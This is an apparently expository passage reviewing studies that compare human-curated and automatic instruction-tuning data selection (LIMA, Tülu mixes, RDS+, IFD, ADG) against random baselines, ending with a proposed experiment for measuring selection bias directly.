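Results on open-ended prompts depended on where the prompts came from. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the DS2 models matched or beat the LIMA models on two general collections of prompts, but lost to them on LIMA's own test prompts. Pang and colleagues attribute the loss to the similarity between LIMA's training and test prompts, a similarity LIMA's developers also acknowledge. The tests on the general collections may in turn have favored DS2, because GPT-4o-mini had also rated the training examples for one of the DS2 sets.

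Even a clear win for DS2 would be weak evidence about bias, because the two sets came from different pools and people hand-picked only 15% of LIMA. A fairer comparison would have people and programs select from the same pool.

### Human mixtures against RDS+

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* comes much closer to this. It uses data from Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, two openly published models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their developers had decided how much data to take from each of many collections. The researchers reassembled the full collections, had automatic selectors choose the same number of examples as the developers had, and compared the resulting models on seven tests.

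| Training set | Tülu 2 pool, 326,000 examples | Tülu 3 pool, 939,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human mix | 49.5 | 73.3 |
| Random | 44.5 | 74.6 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 47.5 | 74.7 |
| IFD | 35.7 | Not reported |
| RDS+, queries from the tests | 50.9 | 76.1 |
| RDS+, Arena Hard queries | 50.4 | 67.3 |
| RDS+, WildChat queries | 47.8 | Not reported |

RDS+ beat the human mix on both pools when its query set came from the same benchmarks as the tests. For school maths, the eight queries were the same examples that appear in each test prompt. Maths also gave RDS+ its largest lead on the Tülu 2 pool, where it scored 35.2 against 22.7 for the human mix. The human mix was slightly ahead over the other six tests, at 53.9 to 53.5. On the Tülu 3 pool, RDS+ led more broadly, finishing ahead on five tests and level on a sixth.

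The researchers also tried queries from outside the tests, taken from Arena Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. RDS+ beat the human mix in one of these three comparisons, by 0.9 points, and lost the other two, by 1.7 and 6.0. On the Tülu 3 pool, RDS+ with Arena Hard queries scored more than seven points below random selection. Whether RDS+ beat the human mix therefore depended heavily on which queries people chose for it.

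The human mixes may have had some of the same advantage. The tests largely follow those in earlier Tülu papers, so the developers probably had similar tests in mind when they set the amounts in each mix. People also chose the collections in the pool, which helped every selector, including the random one. That may be why random selection did slightly better than the human mix on the Tülu 3 pool. Small gaps are uncertain because every result except those for random selection comes from a single training run.

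### What the human mixes kept

The paper lists how many examples each source contributed, which is enough to calculate keep rates for a human selection. These are some of the sources in the Tülu 2 pool:

| Source | In the pool | In the human mix | Keep rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Orca | 4,111,858 | 29,683 | 0.7% |
| Flan v2 | 961,322 | 49,123 | 5.1% |
| WizardLM | 142,802 | 29,810 | 21% |
| ShareGPT | 100,054 | 111,912 | All |
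| Code Alpaca | 20,022 | 20,016 | Almost all |
| Dolly | 15,007 | 0 | 0% |
| Whole pool | 5,817,792 | 326,153 | 5.6% |

ShareGPT makes up 1.7% of the pool and 34% of the human mix. The human mix also has more ShareGPT examples than the pool, because the researchers removed duplicates from the pool. IFD favours ShareGPT too, so both human and automatic selection can lean strongly towards ChatGPT conversations. The developers also left Dolly out of the human mix, although people wrote all of Dolly's examples.

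These rates are far from equal, but that is not necessarily a fault. Open Orca makes up 71% of the pool only because its creators published over four million examples, and a developer building a general assistant would not want to copy that proportion. The developers seem to have set quotas, since several amounts in the Tülu 3 mix are exactly 50,000 or 100,000.

Three sources in the human-selected Tülu 3 mix, with about 111,000 examples between them, concern safety, including when a model should refuse a request. They make up 12% of the mix, twice their share of the pool. None of the seven tests measures safety, so the human mix's scores don't reflect any safety benefit from these examples, and RDS+ had no query aimed at finding them.

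### Automatic selection against chance

Including random selection in a comparison of human and automatic selection shows how much of a result comes from the pool alone. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, compared random selection with six automatic selectors, including IFD and LESS. (A different team developed LESS.) The two pools were OpenHermes 2.5, with about a million examples from 16 sources, and about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. The researchers left out selectors that need an outside rater such as ChatGPT, because rating so many examples would have been too expensive.

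Each selector chose 10,000 examples, and the researchers drew five random sets of the same size. They tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on every set. Six selectors, two pools and two models give 24 average scores to compare with the random ones:

- 5 were higher than all five random scores.
- 9 fell within the random range.
- 10 were lower than all five random scores.

By chance alone, a selector would rank first in a group of six about four times in 24. These selectors ranked first about that often and ranked last far more often.

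The paper's significance tests also found no significant improvement over random selection, with p-values between 0.30 and 0.92. They are weaker evidence than the count because they seem to pool scores from benchmarks with very different ranges, from about 30 to over 80. Against that much variation, a real gain of one or two points would be hard to detect. LESS was also at a disadvantage because its query set was 1,000 random examples from the pool, so it searched for data that resembled the pool in general instead of data for a particular task.

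Xia and colleagues suspected that the selectors did badly because they reduced variety, so they divided OpenHermes into clusters and had four of the selectors take their highest-scoring examples from within each cluster. This raised the average score in six of eight cases. The largest gain was for a selector that keeps examples with high loss, whose average on Llama 3 8B rose from 47.6 to 52.5. But most of the clustered selections still scored below all five random sets. If random selection does well because it preserves the pool's variety, as the researchers believe, a selector's bias can lower a model's performance as well as change what the model is good at.

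One simple rule, taking the longest examples within each cluster, beat every random set on Llama 3 8B, with average scores of 56.2 on OpenHermes and 55.5 on WildChat. On Qwen2 7B, its scores were within the range of the random sets, so the benefit of long examples seems to depend on the model being tuned.

DS2's results vary with the model too. With 10,000 examples, it beat random selection by 2.8 to 4.0 points on Llama 3.1 8B, by 1.8 to 2.7 on Mistral 7B, and by 0.8 to 2.2 on Llama 2 7B. On Llama 2 7B, no DS2 set did better than the whole pool.

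### Rankings that change with the test

Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, tested smaller pools and included selectors that rely on ChatGPT's judgements. They compared AlpaGasus, DEITA, IFD and selection by length with random selection on four pools, ranging from Dolly's 15,000 examples to a WizardLM-style collection of 196,000. They selected up to 10,000 examples at a time, tuned the original LLaMA 7B, and ran four groups of tests.

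DEITA was the only method that consistently beat random selection on AlpacaEval. The other methods' results varied with the pool and the number of examples. On Dolly, IFD did best of all the selectors with 5,000 examples and worst with 10,000, so a team that chose it after a 5,000-example trial would have had the worst selector at 10,000. Some of this variation may be noise, because with only 300 AlpacaEval prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of almost three percentage points.

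The choice of test also changed the ranking. Random selection did worst on MMLU, but was competitive when the researchers averaged scores over a wider group of multiple-choice tests. Results on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit requirements in a prompt, had little relation to those on AlpacaEval, and the two tended to disagree with larger training sets. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise the response that follows an instruction, training on the full pool beat every kind of selection.

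Diddee and Ippolito also removed every example that any selector had chosen and drew random sets from what was left. Models trained on these sets usually did worse than the other models, so the selectors were finding useful examples. But removing the highest-rated, longest and hardest examples also skews the pool, and the result doesn't show that any one selector does better than an ordinary random draw.

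Random selection can also do badly. In *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), models trained on random subsets of 1% to 15% of Alpaca always did worse than the original Alpaca model, while models trained on data chosen by the paper's own selector did better. Alpaca is a small pool with many poor answers, so there is more to gain from filtering it.

### Stronger results in 2026

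More recent work reports larger and more consistent gains over random selection. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, look for instructions to which a model gives varied answers. (They are not the team that developed IFD.) Their method, ADG, works in four steps:

1. The model being tuned answers each instruction five times, with a setting that makes its word choices more random than usual.
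2. The program turns each answer into an embedding of length 1.
3. It measures how far apart the five embeddings are, and whether they differ in several directions or mainly in one.
4. It divides the pool into 1,000 clusters of similar instructions and keeps the highest-scoring examples in each, in proportion to the cluster's size.

If μ is the average of the five embeddings, the two measures are

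D = 1 − |μ|²

I = 1 − (variation along the main direction ÷ total variation)

and the final score is 0.6D + 0.4I. Five identical answers have an average of length 1, so D is zero. If the answers fall into just two tight groups, such as "yes" and "no", D can be large, but I is close to zero because all the variation lies along the line between the groups. The method therefore favours instructions with at least three distinct kinds of answer.

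The table gives average scores on six tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding. Every selector chose 10,000 examples, and each score is the mean of five runs.

| Model and pool | Random | Best other selector | ADG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 46.1 | 49.4 | 50.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, WizardLM | 48.0 | 50.4 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, CoT | 38.7 | 44.3 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 66.8 | 68.1 | 69.1 |
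| Qwen2.5 7B, WizardLM | 64.7 | 66.4 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CoT | 60.1 | 61.8 | 62.7 |

ADG beat random selection by 2.3 to 6.5 points. The seven other selectors in the study beat random selection in 28 of 42 comparisons. The study's pools have only 52,000 to 100,000 examples, which may partly explain the contrast with Xia and colleagues' results.

The gains are sensitive to ADG's settings. On Alpaca-GPT4 with Llama 3 8B, the researchers tried ten variations, changing the number of answers, their randomness, the number of clusters or the use of the two measures. Only two variations stayed more than a point above random selection, and three fell more than two points below it. Using either measure (D or I) alone did worse than random selection. So did sampling ten answers instead of five, although more answers should give a more precise measurement. Li and colleagues suggest that extra answers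 add noise, but the default settings may also be partly tuned to this pool and these tests. But those settings also worked on the other pools and on Qwen2.5, which would be unlikely if the gain came only from tuning.

Li and colleagues also used GPT-4o to sort the instructions in Alpaca-GPT4 into ten types, to check how ADG changed the mix of tasks. ADG's selection had a larger share of maths and of questions with a fixed set of choices than the pool, and a smaller share of writing and general knowledge. The mix changed even though ADG selected from each cluster in proportion to its size, so proportional quotas for one set of categories don't guarantee a proportional mix in another.

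The researchers present this shift as an advantage because disagreement on such tasks more often reflects a difference that a model can learn from. That may be true for reasoning, but none of the six tests measures writing, so if this selection made a model write worse, its scores would not drop.

*H-MSAE* (2026), published in November, tested another automatic selector, which chose 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in Tülu 3's data. Models trained on its selection beat those trained on a random selection or the full set at all three scales tested. Its advantage over other selectors was larger on subjective tests than on objective ones. The 939,000 figure matches the size of the mix that Tülu 3's developers had built, so the program seems to have improved on a human selection by narrowing it further, rather than replacing the people who made it.

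### Why test scores can't settle premise 4

Together, these experiments suggest that a good automatic selector can beat random selection, and sometimes a human mix, on a given set of tests. They don't show that it is less biased. A test score measures what a trained model can do, not how far the selected data departs from a target. If q(g) is a group's share of the target and s(g) is its share of the selected set, one way to measure that departure is

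distance = ½ Σ |s(g) − q(g)|

A distance of 0 means the mixes are the same. A distance of 40% means a team would have to replace 40% of the selected examples to reach the target mix.

This distance can be calculated for three of the training sets from the source counts for the Tülu 2 pool. The table gives the distance to two possible targets: the pool's mix, and a mix as even across sources as the small sources allow.

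| Training set | Distance from the pool's mix | Distance from an even mix | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | About 0% | 59% | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 59% | 0% | 47.5 |
| Human mix | 63% | 23% | 49.5 |

If bias is measured against the pool, the least biased set has the lowest score and the most biased set has the highest. If it is measured against an even mix, the balanced random set is the least biased, followed by the human mix. The scores are the same whichever target is used, so we can't use them to tell which set is closest to it.

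Test scores also miss losses in areas the tests don't cover, such as safety and writing in the experiments above. Someone would have to suspect a particular loss before adding a test to expose it. Counting the selected examples by group would reveal the loss without training a model.

### A direct test of bias

A better experiment would measure the selections first and the models second. It could work as follows:

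1. **Set the target.** Before anyone selects data, the researchers publish the mix they want by topic and language. For contested political questions, they also set the share of answers that argue for each side.
2. **Build the pool.** They collect 10,000 examples in those proportions, so that a random draw would be unbiased.
3. **Add matched pairs.** Some examples appear in two versions of equal quality, such as the same exchange in English and Spanish, or equally well-argued essays for and against a policy.
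4. **Select.** Several human panels, several automatic selectors and a random draw each choose 2,000 examples, working from the same written description of the target.
5. **Compare the selections.** The researchers calculate keep rates for each group and the distance of each selection from the target.
6. **Compare the models.** They tune the same base model on each selection and test it on new requests from the target, with separate results for each group.

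The matched pairs, which give the same exchange in English and Spanish, are meant to separate bias from quality. A selector may keep fewer Spanish examples overall because the Spanish answers in the pool are worse. But if it keeps the English version of an exchange more often than an equally good Spanish version, quality can't be the reason. People fluent in both languages would have to check that the two versions are equally good.

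Using several human panels would show whether their biases cancel out or are shared. For the same reason, the experiment should include raters from different companies and more than one prompt. Comparing one carefully designed program with one tired reviewer, or one poorly designed program with one alert reviewer, would be unfair.

The pool also has to be large enough to distinguish bias from chance. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the pool, or 200 examples. An unbiased selector that keeps a fifth of the pool would keep about 40 of them, with a standard deviation of 5.6. A selector with a slant as strong as AlpaGasus's against coding would keep about 27, more than two standard deviations below 40. For a group of 100 examples, the same slant would be hard to tell from chance. The experiment could therefore test groups that make up at least 2% of the pool, but smaller groups would need a larger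 pool. At a minute per example, each reader would need about 167 hours to read all 10,000, which is feasible but a lot of work.

The researchers could test whether a slant affects the trained model by repeating the last step with quotas. Each selector would keep its own ranking of examples but take the target number from each group. If results for a neglected group improved, the slant had probably been causing harm. Xia and colleagues did something similar in their clustering experiment but measured only overall scores.

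The results might be mixed. For example, programs could be closer than people to the target on topics but further from it on languages. Premise 4 would then be true only for some purposes.

Of the experiments described here, the one in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* comes closest to this design. It has a shared pool, a human selection, several automatic ones, a random baseline, and a breakdown by source. However, it has no target fixed in advance, no labels for language and viewpoint, and at most one human selection from each pool. The researchers have released their data, so others could label the selected examples by topic and language and compare the keep rates without training new models.
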